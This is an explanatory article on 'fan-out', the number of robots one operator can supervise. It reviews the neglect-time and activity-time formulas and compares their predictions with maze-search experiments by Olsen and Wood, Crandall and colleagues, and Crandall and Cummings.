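# Experimental tests of predicted fan-out against measured multi-robot operator performance

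## Fan-out and the ways of measuring it

Fan-out is the number of robots or vehicles that one person can run effectively at the same time. The term comes from research on human-robot interaction. In the basic case, one operator supervises several identical robots that work on separate tasks, and instructs one robot while the others carry on alone. A driver who steers a car by hand has a fan-out of one. A robot that can follow a route or search a room without help leaves the operator some attention for other robots.

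Armed forces have long wanted one operator to control several uncrewed aircraft. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007), in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, described an effort to invert the usual ratio of several operators to one aircraft. Some units now work this way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system at the front in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator flies a drone by hand only in the final minutes. Scarce manpower is a large part of the reason. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported on a Ukrainian unit that assigns one pilot to a raid by five bomber drones.

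Designers would like to know how many robots one person can control before they build the system or hire the crew. Past experience is a poor guide because the number varies widely. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. Testing every team size is slow because operators differ and a realistic task can last hours. A formula that predicted team size from two measured times would avoid most of that testing. Such formulas date from the early 2000s and are still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, cites fan-out as the way researchers estimate how many drones one person can control.

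### Neglect time, interaction time and activity time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time (NT) as how long an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a minimum chosen by the designer. At first the robot makes good progress on its last instruction. Later it finishes that instruction, drifts off course or meets an obstacle, so its expected performance declines with time since the operator last attended to it.

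Neglect time depends on the chosen threshold and the environment as well as the robot. A stricter threshold shortens it, and so does a harder environment. For example, a robot that stops at obstacles can run longer in an open field than among rocks and trees.

Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to a robot to restore its performance. Most of that time is usually spent picking out the robot that needs help, recalling what it was doing and working out what it should do next, and the rest is spent handling the mouse or joystick. Published definitions differ slightly on what "restore" means. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines IT as the time needed to bring the robot to peak performance. Cummings and Mitchell define it as the time needed to reach an acceptable level, which can be shorter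 for the same robot and operator.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot at a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that this was because operators who saw a dead end coming redirected the robot before it got there, and often gave it short, safe goals because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood also lacked a good measure of how far a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention to it.

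They therefore turned to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Activity time is easier to record and reflects what operators actually do, but it depends on the operator as well as the robot. A nervous operator produces short activity times even with a capable robot. Neglect time also depends on the operator when it is measured in real use. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person thinks it can.

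### Two formulas for the same number

The older formula follows from a timetable. Suppose that a robot can run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The operator serves robot A for 15 seconds and leaves it. Before A needs help again, 60 seconds are available, and four more interactions of 15 seconds fit into them. The operator can serve B, C, D and E in turn and come back to A exactly when its neglect time runs out. Four other robots plus the original make five:

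FO = NT/IT + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

A sixth robot would make A wait 75 seconds, 15 seconds over its limit. If the ratio is not a whole number, the operator has to round it down.

Olsen and Goodrich reached the same result from the share of the operator's time that each robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT), which they call robot attention demand. Here that share is 15/75, or one fifth, so fan-out, its inverse, is 5.

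Olsen and Wood's formula uses activity time instead:

FO = AT/IT

To connect the two, they let O stand for the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active, so that

AT = O × IT + NT

A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering (O = 1) and has almost no neglect time, so AT is barely larger than IT and fan-out is about one. A factory robot stands still while a technician sets it up (O = 0). If it works for sixty days after one day of setup, AT/IT is 60.

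Dividing the relation by IT gives AT/IT = NT/IT + O. When O = 1, the two formulas agree. When O = 0, they differ by one robot, and in the worked example AT/IT gives four while NT/IT + 1 gives five. They differ because NT/IT + 1 counts all the robots under supervision, while AT/IT counts only those at work. The operator in the example supervises five robots, but at any moment one of them is idle while it receives instructions. The choice of formula alone can therefore create a gap of up to one robot between a prediction and a measurement, which is a large share of the total for a small team.

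### What the formulas take for granted

The timetable works only under rather strict conditions:

- The robots are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's.
- The averages are stable, so that times measured with one team size also hold for the others.
- No two robots need attention at once, and so no queue forms.
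- The operator switches between robots instantly.
- The operator has perfect awareness, and always knows which robot needs help and what is wrong with it.

If any of the last three fails, some robot goes without help for longer than the timetable allows, and the formula overestimates fan-out. The five-robot example has no slack, because the operator is busy for all 75 seconds of each cycle. If one interaction takes 25 seconds instead of 15, every later robot gets its turn 10 seconds late, and the delay persists until another interaction is shorter than usual. For this reason, Cummings and Mitchell, who add the time that vehicles spend waiting to the formula, describe the original as an ideal upper bound.

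The fan-out estimate is an upper bound only while its other assumptions hold, and they can fail in either direction. Robots that must coordinate with each other need extra attention, which lowers the actual fan-out. If robots can stand in for one another, the operator can ignore one for a while with little loss of performance, which may raise it. Average times can also change with team size. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found that people with only a few robots tended to micromanage them, which shortened the neglect periods. A designer who measured neglect time with such a small team would underestimate what the same person could do with a larger one.

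### Three ways to measure the outcome

A prediction needs something to be compared with, and researchers have measured fan-out in more than one way.

Olsen and Wood mostly measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. They gave the operator many more robots than anyone could use, counted at regular intervals how many were active, and averaged the counts. This method needs only one session to produce a figure, but the surplus robots distract the operator, and an active robot may be doing nothing useful. The method also requires more robots than the operator can use, because an operator with four robots can never have more than four active.

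A more direct method is to find the performance plateau, the team size beyond which adding robots no longer improves the result. The experimenter varies the number of robots and records task performance, such as the number of targets found. This measures what designers care about, but it takes many sessions. Olsen and Wood estimated that finding a plateau between 4 and 12 robots would take about eight runs, each repeated many times to average out differences between people and tasks.

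The last method is to fix a standard and find the largest team that meets it. The standard may apply to the robots, such as a minimum performance for every vehicle, or to the operator, such as a limit on the share of time spent busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the worked example, each robot takes 20 per cent of the operator's time, so a 70 per cent limit would allow three robots where the formula gives five.

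These methods can give different results even on the same data. The figures below are an invented example of one operator searching a building with teams of different sizes.

| Robots in team | Average active robots | Targets found | Missions with no robot lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 8 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 14 | 93% |
| 6 | 4.4 | 18 | 81% |
| 8 | 4.9 | 18 | 66% |
| 12 | 5.1 | 18 | 48% |

Fan-out is about five when measured as the average number of active robots in the largest team. It is six when measured by the plateau, the team size beyond which larger teams find no more targets. Requiring at least 90 per cent of missions to end without a lost robot gives a fan-out of four, while requiring 80 per cent gives six and 95 per cent gives two. A formula that predicted five would therefore look right by the first measure, too low by the plateau and too high by the 90 per cent standard.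 A report that a formula "overestimates" fan-out is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which measure the researchers used.

Task saturation, in which the task has no useful work for another robot no matter how able the operator is, can further distort measured fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a search with two targets, where a third robot adds nothing. The same happens when robots start in one corner and block each other's way. The plateau at six in the invented table could mean that the operator had run out of attention or that the building had only 18 targets, and we can't tell which from the number of targets found.

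### What a real test needs

A proper test compares a fan-out predicted beforehand with one observed afterwards. The comparison means little unless researchers obtain the prediction's inputs independently of the outcome, measure the outcome itself, and vary the team size.

Independent inputs are the hardest to get, because most of an interaction takes place in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood rearranged their formula, dividing activity time by measured fan-out, and called the result interaction effort (IE). IE is a sensible score for comparing interfaces, but it cannot serve as an input to a prediction, because replacing IT with AT/FO in the formula returns FO whatever the data. Crandall and colleagues avoided this circularity by estimating neglect and interaction times for a single robot, in sessions where people had to divide their attention between that robot and other work. They then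 checked the resulting predictions against a separate group of operators. Another option is to measure the inputs at one team size, which Crandall and Cummings call the measured condition, and predict the results for other sizes.

Many published estimates of fan-out lack the measured outcome needed to test them. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), on training robots for manipulation tasks, records how much human help one robot needs and multiplies that by the number of robots. For one task, 21 seconds of intervention in 2,472 seconds of running implies that ten robots would occupy an operator 8.5 per cent of the time. The same ratio would allow 117 robots if the operator were occupied 100 per cent of the time, though the paper does not claim this. It states that this was not a multi-robot experiment and that the averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting.

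Varying the team size matters because researchers can find a limit only when operators exceed it. If every participant copes with four vehicles, the limit could be four or nine. Researchers can measure the average number of active robots using one oversized team, but they can tell whether the extra robots helped only by comparing team sizes.

Studies that lack one of these elements can still be informative. Recording how teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots perform is useful to anyone choosing between those team sizes, even without a prediction. Applying two formulas to the same data shows how much their differing terms matter. But if one formula gives eight vehicles and the other three, only a measured fan-out can show which is closer.

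## Maze-search experiments on the fan-out equation

Olsen and Wood tested FO = AT/IT on students who searched simulated mazes. They could measure activity time and fan-out by recording which robots were moving, but they could not observe interaction time. So they tested the equation indirectly, by calculating interaction time from the other two quantities and checking whether it behaved as expected.

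### The task and the three robots

A program generated random mazes with a given size, density of obstacles and number of targets. The operator had to get a robot to touch every target as quickly as possible. The operator set each robot's goal by dragging a small square on the map to wherever the robot should go next.

Three types of robot shared this interface and differed only in how they dealt with obstacles:

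- The simple robot heads straight for its goal and stops at the first obstacle.
- The bounce robot bounces off obstacles and keeps moving as long as some local move brings it closer to the goal. It never backs up, so dead ends trap it.
- The plan robot sees every obstacle within a fixed radius and works out a new path after each move. It avoids small dead ends but not those larger than its radius.

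Olsen and Wood used a simulation partly to avoid building about fifteen physical robots with identical interfaces. Simulated robots never crash or fall into holes, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. Olsen and Wood expected this to change activity times without affecting the equation, but did not test this.

### Task saturation and unmotivated volunteers

In the earliest runs, all the robots started in the upper left corner of the maze. The edge of the explored area was short at first and had room for only a few robots. Once the leading robots had moved on, operators tended to stay with them instead of bringing up the others. Fan-out was low because of task saturation, not the operators' limits. Olsen and Wood then spread the robots around the edge of the maze, which removed the problem but made the search less realistic.

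They had also planned to compare two displays, one that showed the whole maze and one that hid areas no robot had visited. The two displays turned out to create different tasks. When operators could see the targets, they only had to plan routes to them, and extra robots ran out of useful work much sooner. All the later races used hidden mazes.

Some saturation remained even then. In 18 runs by eight people with plan robots, the average number of active robots rose while operators got the team moving and fell as fewer targets remained. Fan-out averaged over the whole run includes both slow periods, so it understates how many robots the operator ran at the busiest point.

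*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, describes a later experiment that had the same difficulty. Either one or two operators were given six bomb-sniffing robots and five buildings, and active robots were counted every 30 seconds. Operators working alone averaged 3.47 active robots, and those in pairs averaged 2.19 each. Bombs found per person fell from 5 to 3.56, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whetten and colleagues concluded that the task was saturated and that a lower fan-out need not mean worse performance. The evidence is fairly weak, because the groups were small and two people sharing six robots cannot average more than three each.

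Olsen and Wood's other early problem was motivation. They paid students to take part, and some collected the money without trying to be quick. Videotapes showed that many could easily have run more robots than they did. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to races. Eight people sat in one room with identical workstations and mazes, and the first three in each race won cash. Fan-out was much higher in the races and varied less. However, the races measured short bursts of competitive effort, and people on a long shift would probably have a lower fan-out.

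### Why interaction effort should stay constant

The test uses interaction effort, IE = AT/FO. All three robots had the same interface, so Olsen and Wood reasoned that a command should take the operator the same time whichever robot received it. If FO = AT/IT holds, a better robot should raise activity time and fan-out in the same proportion, leaving AT/FO unchanged.

Olsen and Wood call interaction effort unitless because they wanted to avoid claiming that they had measured interaction time itself. However, interaction effort is a time divided by a number of robots, so it has units of time. The units don't affect comparisons between two interfaces, which depend only on the ratio of their scores.

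Olsen and Goodrich had earlier derived interaction effort from the older formula, which gives

IE = NT/(FO − 1)

This version divides by fan-out minus one, so it becomes unstable when fan-out is close to one. One of the races produced a fan-out of 1.12, which would make the divisor 0.12. If the true fan-out were 1.02, the calculated effort would be six times as large. A fan-out below one would make the effort negative. AT/FO avoids both problems.

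### Results with two densities of obstacles

In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types, for 64 races in all. Every race had 18 robots available and 10 targets to find, and obstacles filled 35 per cent of the maze. A second competition reduced the obstacles to 22 per cent.

| Obstacles | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
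|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The first competition fits the hypothesis well. From the simple to the plan robots, activity time grew by a factor of 3.3 and fan-out by a factor of 3.5, while effort stayed within about 10 per cent. Removing obstacles increased both activity time and fan-out for every robot, as Olsen and Wood had predicted.

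In the second competition, however, effort was 26 per cent higher for the bounce robots than for the plan robots. Analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages, showed no significant difference in either competition. But with only eight people in each, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and Olsen and Wood give no standard deviations from which to estimate how large that difference might have been. In their next competition, a gap of 23 per cent was significant.

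These races did not compare teams of different sizes, so they could not have located a performance plateau. The plateau curve in *Fan-out* only illustrates the idea. The races are still sometimes cited as evidence of a plateau. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of how people steer large swarms of simple robots, credits Olsen and Wood's experiments with one at about eight robots.

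### Where effort did not stay constant

In the third competition, Olsen and Wood repeated the first but cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so the maze no longer fitted on the screen and operators had to scroll.

| Robot | Fan-out with scrolling | Effort without scrolling | Effort with scrolling | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 46% |
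| Bounce | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 25% |
| Plan | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 26% |

Effort rose for every robot type, as a useful interface score should when the interface gets worse. However, it was no longer equal across the three types, and the simple robots took significantly more effort than the other two. After watching the operators, Olsen and Wood concluded that the interaction had changed. With the simple robots, where fan-out was barely above one, people stayed with a single robot and spent nearly all their time entering commands, while with the more capable robots they spent more time planning.

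A fourth competition varied the robots' speed. A faster robot reaches an obstacle sooner, so speed changes activity time while the robot's intelligence and the interface stay the same.

| Robot | Speed | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 3.05 |
| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 3.09 |
| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| Bounce | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
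| Bounce | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Bounce | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
| Bounce | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| Bounce | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

Fan-out fell as speed increased for both types of robot. For the bounce robots, effort also dropped, by 28 per cent between the lowest and highest speeds. Olsen and Wood attribute this drop to operators spending less time monitoring robots and switching between them when fewer are active. Monitoring and switching are two of the four components into which they divide interaction time. But for the simple robots, effort rose at the highest speed, where people could not keep even one robot going all the time.

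Both trends could be real if effort falls as fan-out drops to about one robot, then rises as fan-out drops further. Only one speed produced a fan-out below one, which is not enough data to establish this. Either way, interaction time is not a fixed property of the interface, as it would have to be for a designer to reuse one robot's value in the formula for another.

### How much of the equation is true by definition

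The test has a deeper problem, which comes from a theorem about queues. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each stays. If 100 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop holds 50 customers on average. The result is exact for any completed record, however irregular the arrivals, because each minute a customer spends in the shop counts towards both the average stay and the average number present.

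The same reasoning applies to robots. Each command starts a spell of activity, and activity time is the average length of those spells. Therefore

average active robots = commands per unit of time × average activity time

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of active robots. Dividing activity time by that number leaves

AT/FO = 1/(commands per unit of time) = average time between commands

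In a hypothetical 600-second run, an operator gives 200 commands, each of which keeps a robot active for 15 seconds. That makes 3,000 robot-seconds of activity, or an average of five active robots. Interaction effort is 15/5, or 3 seconds, and the average time between commands is 600/200, also 3 seconds. The two would be equal even if the operator had ignored the robots for half the run.

The match in the published data is only approximate because Olsen and Wood sampled the number of active robots at intervals. Their effort scores also differ slightly from the ratio of the published averages. For the simple robots in the first competition, 4.36/1.46 is 2.99, but the table lists 3.06. They may have calculated effort for each run and then averaged.

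Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time by assuming the fan-out equation, so these experiments could not have disproved it. Little makes a similar point about the theorem, which he says puts its users "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". The experiments could have disproved the claim that effort is constant, which is a claim about how often people give commands. In the first competition, operators gave a command about every three units of time (probably seconds, though the tables do not state the unit), whichever robots they had.

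The command rate stayed steady, though it could easily have fallen. Operators might have slowed down with the plan robots, which needed new instructions less often, or taken longer over each of the more distant goals. We would expect a steady rate if operators were busy throughout and each command took about the same time, as the fan-out equation describes.

The command rate cannot confirm that the operators were busy, though, because the time between commands includes any idle time. An operator who is bored, or who has nowhere useful to send another robot (task saturation), gives fewer commands. This raises the measured interaction effort even though the interface is no worse. The races and the rearranged starting positions were therefore essential to measuring effort as well as fan-out. Even in the races, a drop in idle time could have hidden longer interactions with one type of robot.

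Timing the interactions directly avoids the circularity. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room in which a player directs robots that collect keys and open locks. In the first version, the player cannot watch the robots continuously from the overall map, which helps the software isolate and record the time spent with each one. The software measures fan-out separately by counting active robots, so AT/IT can differ from the measured fan-out, which would contradict the equation.

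### A partial prediction from the published data

Olsen and Wood's tables allow a rough test that is less circular. The simple robot's effort in the first competition, 3.06, can stand in for interaction time with the other robots. The predicted fan-out is then 7.82/3.06 = 2.6 for the bounce robot and 14.42/3.06 = 4.7 for the plan robot. The table below also applies 3.06 to the second competition, which used sparser mazes.

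| Obstacles | Robot | Predicted fan-out | Measured fan-out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Bounce | 2.6 | 2.94 | −13% |
| 35% | Plan | 4.7 | 5.11 | −8% |
| 22% | Simple | 1.6 | 1.84 | −11% |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.7 | 3.36 | +10% |
| 22% | Plan | 7.9 | 9.09 | −13% |

Four of the five predictions are too low and one is too high, all by 8 to 13 per cent. They are close enough to be useful in design.

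The speed test gives larger errors. The bounce robot at speed 15 had an effort of 2.53, which predicts a fan-out of 13.54/2.53 = 5.4 at speed 3, about a fifth more than the measured 4.44. Predicting from speed 3 to speed 15 gives 1.2, 29 per cent below the measured 1.62. The overestimate is more worrying, because designers are more likely to time people with a few active robots and extrapolate to many than the reverse.

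All of these calculations use activity times from the same runs as the fan-out they predict. A designer who has not yet run those sessions would need to estimate the activity times.

### The failed measurement of neglect time

Olsen and Wood had hoped to measure neglect time in advance, without an operator, but the times were consistently too long to fit the equation. They did not publish the size of the error, but any such error would produce a proportional error in predicted fan-out. If an advance measurement had given twice the plan robot's activity time of 14.42, the equation would have predicted about ten robots instead of five.

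Operators redirected robots early because they judged progress differently from the advance test, in which the clock ran as long as the robot kept moving towards its goal. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach a target quickly while heading into a dead end.

The short goals that operators preferred also shortened the robots' activity, because a robot stops when it reaches a nearby goal even if it could have gone much farther. Operators set such goals partly out of distrust, but according to Olsen and Goodrich, people also ignore abilities they do not understand. If an operator is unsure how a robot finds its own way around obstacles, the operator plans the route and gives the robot one short leg at a time.

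Operators also sometimes watched a robot while it moved. The robot was active during that time, but the operator was not free to attend to another, and Olsen and Wood could not correct for this overlap.

The neglect times obtained in advance ranked the three robot types as expected, with longer times for the more intelligent robots. They were good enough to compare robots but not to predict how many a person could run. Activity time fitted the equation better, but measuring it requires an operator. Perkins and colleagues later built a model that treats the robot's ability and the operator's estimate of it as separate quantities.

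## Predictions checked against new operators and other team sizes

Crandall and colleagues used measurements of single robots to predict, before testing, how a different group of people would perform with three robots. Crandall and Cummings used measurements from one team size to predict the results for others. Olsen and Wood never predicted a result before measuring it.

### Performance curves from enforced neglect

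Neglect time is a single number, so it does not show how fast a robot's performance declines. Crandall and colleagues measured the whole decline. For each short interval in a maze, they divided the progress a robot made towards its goal by the most it could have made at top speed. A robot travelling the shortest route at full speed scores 1, a stationary robot scores 0, and a robot going the wrong way scores below 0.

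Two curves then describe each combination of robot and interface. The neglect curve plots average performance against time since the operator turned away, and the attention curve plots it against time since the operator came back. Performance may keep falling at the start of the attention curve, because the operator needs a little time to work out what the robot has been doing. Both curves depend on the environment, so the researchers estimated them separately for simple and complex mazes.

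To draw the curves, Crandall and colleagues needed operators to leave a robot alone for known lengths of time, so they used secondary tasks to keep them away. An operator attended to a robot for as long as they wanted, then clicked a button to leave it. The software picked a random period during which the operator could not return, and gave them a second robot to steer or two-digit arithmetic to do. For robots that could follow a list of waypoints, the periods ranged from 10 to 60 seconds.

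These goals came from real operators who knew they could not return at once, whereas Olsen and Wood's advance measurement used random goals. But in normal use people cut neglect periods short, so the curves show what a robot can do when left alone but not how long an operator will leave it.

Forty students with no experience of the robots produced the first set of curves in 120 ten-minute sessions. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of capacity, while robots steered by joystick or directed one junction at a time were at or near zero.

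Eight people then repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, playing Tetris as the secondary task. The waypoint robot again tolerated neglect better, but it no longer had a clear overall advantage over the robot that took directions at each junction. The real robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so a waypoint on the map did not always correspond to the right place in the building. Predictions for real robots therefore need to use curves measured on such robots.

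### From one robot to a team

Suppose the operator returns to a robot whenever its expected performance drops to some minimum. The two curves then give a neglect time, an interaction time and an average performance over the whole cycle. A lower minimum lets the operator stay away longer, but average performance falls and the robot may take longer to recover.

Predicting a team's performance means choosing one of these combinations for each robot. In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) assumed that operators choose the combinations that give the best team result. The only limit is the operator's time, so the robots' shares of attention, each equal to IT/(IT + NT), cannot add up to more than one.

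The following invented figures show how this works for identical robots.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Share of attention | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 1/2 | 70% |
| 20 s | 10 s | 1/3 | 60% |
| 30 s | 10 s | 1/4 | 45% |
| 40 s | 10 s | 1/5 | 34% |

With two robots, each can have half the operator's attention, and the team's output equals that of 1.4 perfect robots. Three robots at 60 per cent produce 1.8. Four at 45 per cent also produce 1.8, and five sharing attention equally would produce only 1.7, so the predicted fan-out is three. This calculation predicts the team's performance as well as its capacity, whereas NT/IT + 1 predicts only capacity.

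Crandall and colleagues found that each type of robot they measured performed best with a certain share of the operator's attention, and that further interaction made it perform worse.

### A test with three robots

The test used two types of robot in simulated mazes that were unexplored at the start. The operator clicked a button to tell the turn-by-turn robot what to do at the next junction. For the route-planning robot, the operator placed a marker on the map and the robot found its own way there, guessing at a route through unexplored areas.

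The curves came from thirteen people, who each completed six five-minute sessions. A separate group then ran teams of three robots in the same mazes. This group had 24 people according to Crandall and colleagues' 2005 paper, but 23 according to the 2003 paper. Each team had zero to three route-planning robots, and the rest were turn-by-turn robots. There were always three goals on the map. A new one appeared whenever a robot collected one, and the mission ended after nine.

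The model predicts performance as a percentage of perfect performance, which the researchers converted into a completion time. For example, if each robot has to travel 3,600 inches and moves at 40 per cent of its top speed of 30 inches per second, the mission takes 300 seconds. They had 9 to 15 missions for each combination of team and maze difficulty.

Predicted and observed mission times agreed closely in the simplest mazes. The model also ranked the four teams almost correctly at every level of difficulty. Teams with more route-planning robots generally finished faster. The model's rankings would have been good enough for a designer who only needed to choose which team to build.

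The absolute predictions failed for teams of two or three turn-by-turn robots in complex mazes. People finished these missions much sooner than predicted. The workload was extremely high, and operators coped by posting robots in different parts of the maze, which Crandall and colleagues compare to a zone defence in sport. When a goal appeared in a robot's zone, the operator guided that robot to it. Otherwise, the operator ignored the robot and worked with the others.

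This strategy depended on a difference between the two groups' tasks. Each robot had its own goal in the sessions that supplied the curves, but in the three-robot missions any robot could collect any goal, so the robots were no longer independent. A robot parked in an empty zone scores zero on the moment-by-moment measure, yet it saves a long trip if a goal later appears nearby. The error is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption of independence than against the accuracy of the curves.

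Everyone in the test group had three robots, so the study tested predictions of performance, not capacity. In the conditions with the largest errors, the model predicted that two robots would do as well as three, which is an implicit claim about capacity. Crandall and colleagues suggest that the model was correctly identifying overloaded operators, and operators did ignore some of their robots in those conditions. But nobody ran a team of two, so we can't tell whether the third robot helped.

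### Observed fan-out with two to eight robots

Crandall and Cummings varied the team size. Twelve people, most of them students, had eight minutes to direct simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze before it blew up. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

To collect an object, the operator sent a robot to it, then found a named city on a map of the United States, and then directed the robot to an exit. The map search stood in for identifying something in a video image. Labels beside each robot's button showed when the robot had reached its goal, needed help with an object or had to leave.

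Each person had one session with each of four team sizes (2, 4, 6 and 8 robots), then repeated their first two sessions. Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average, significantly fewer than teams of any larger size. The average rose by about three objects as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off. The difference between four and six robots was only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

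Object counts understate what the larger teams achieved, because objects counted the same wherever they were found. Small teams mostly collected objects near the exits, while larger teams also fetched objects from deep inside the maze.

Losses also rose with team size and were clearly higher in teams of six or eight than in teams of two or four. People misjudged how fast robots moved or how long they would need to find a city, and sent too many robots into the maze near the end. Collections levelled off at six robots, but losses had already risen by then, so Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out between four and six.

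That range depends on the scoring rule, which subtracts one object for each robot lost. If four robots collect 10 objects and lose half a robot on average, while six collect 11 and lose 1.5, both teams score 9.5. If each lost robot counts as three objects instead, the smaller team wins by 8.5 to 6.5, and if lost robots don't count, the larger team wins by 11 to 10.

Task saturation probably did not cause the plateau. Each session offered 22 objects, and even the largest teams left about half of them behind. There may have been some saturation at the start, when a team of eight had more robots than known objects. The map showed only six objects at first and revealed two more each minute.

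### Times measured at each team size

Crandall and Cummings (2008) give the average times from this experiment in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*. They estimated interaction time from mouse activity, including about 1.7 seconds for choosing a robot. Neglect time ran from the end of an interaction until the robot reached its goal or the operator returned to the robot. Wait time (WT) ran from the robot's arrival at its goal until the operator returned.

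The last two columns below follow from these averages. One full cycle for a robot lasts IT + NT + WT, and in that time the operator interacts once with every robot in the team.

| Robots | IT | NT | WT | Share of time each robot waited | Share of operator's time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 18% | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 33% | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 43% | 90% |
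| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 50% | 93% |

Interaction time fell by only about 2.5 seconds as team size increased from two robots to eight, so a designer could have measured it with any of these teams. Neglect time more than doubled, although the robots' software stayed the same.

One of the two reasons Crandall and Cummings give is that people with few robots had time to micromanage them. The robots sometimes explored unknown parts of the maze to look for a shorter route. This could look like a mistake, and operators with only two robots tended to step in and change the route or goal. People with larger teams paid less attention to individual movements, so more robots reached their goals without interruption.

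The other reason is that larger teams went after objects deeper in the maze, so their robots had farther to travel before they needed help. The averages do not show how much of the increase came from each cause. The distinction matters for design because better training might reduce micromanagement but would not change the distances.

With eight robots, operators rarely had time to interrupt them, so the neglect time of 52 seconds is probably close to the robots' actual limit. The robots stopped because they had reached their goals and could not choose new ones.

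### Four predictions of fan-out

Crandall and Cummings tested four ways of predicting fan-out. They calculated each method's predictions from the data for each team size in turn. A good method should be accurate and consistent, giving the same answer whichever team size the data came from.

| Method | From 2 robots | From 4 robots | From 6 robots | From 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
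| NT/IT + 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Performance-based | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The observed fan-out was four to six. The second and third rows are calculated from the average times above. Crandall and Cummings report the number of active robots only for teams of eight, where it was about four. The active-robot row shows estimates from the measured times, counting every robot that was not waiting. The estimate for a team of eight is also 4.0.

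Only three of the sixteen predictions fall between four and six, and none is higher. Crandall and Cummings also count the NT/IT + 1 prediction from six robots as within that range, since it rounds to four. Either way, the predictions were typically too low, which is surprising for a formula that Cummings and Mitchell describe as an upper bound.

The average number of active robots is Olsen and Wood's measure of fan-out, used here as a prediction. This measure requires a team with more robots than the operator can use, and only the team of eight met that condition.

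The original formula, NT/IT + 1, behaves almost the same way because its prediction equals the average number of active robots divided by the share of time the operator was busy. With two robots, an average of 1.65 were active and the operator was busy 74 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts 1.65/0.74, or 2.2. This estimates how many robots the operator could keep active if they used the remaining 26 per cent of the time as productively as the rest.

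That estimate is sound only if operators use their time equally well with small and large teams. Operators with two robots spent most of their time on interactions, many of which they would have skipped if busier, but the formula counts them all as necessary. With eight robots, operators had little time for unnecessary interactions, and the prediction rose to 4.3.

**NT/(IT + WT) + 1.** The predictions from Cummings and Mitchell's version barely varied, because wait time and neglect time both rose with team size and their effects roughly cancelled out. Crandall and Cummings take this consistency as a sign that predictions should include a measure of how well operators divide their attention.

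All four fan-out predictions were wrong. Each was below two, so a designer who rounded down would have assigned each operator one robot, even though people collected significantly more objects with four robots than with two.

The consistency may not extend to larger teams either. Robots in a team of eight waited so long partly because of the team's size. In a team of twenty they would wait even longer, but neglect time would stop growing once robots regularly reached their goals. The formula would then give a fan-out close to one, regardless of the operator's ability.

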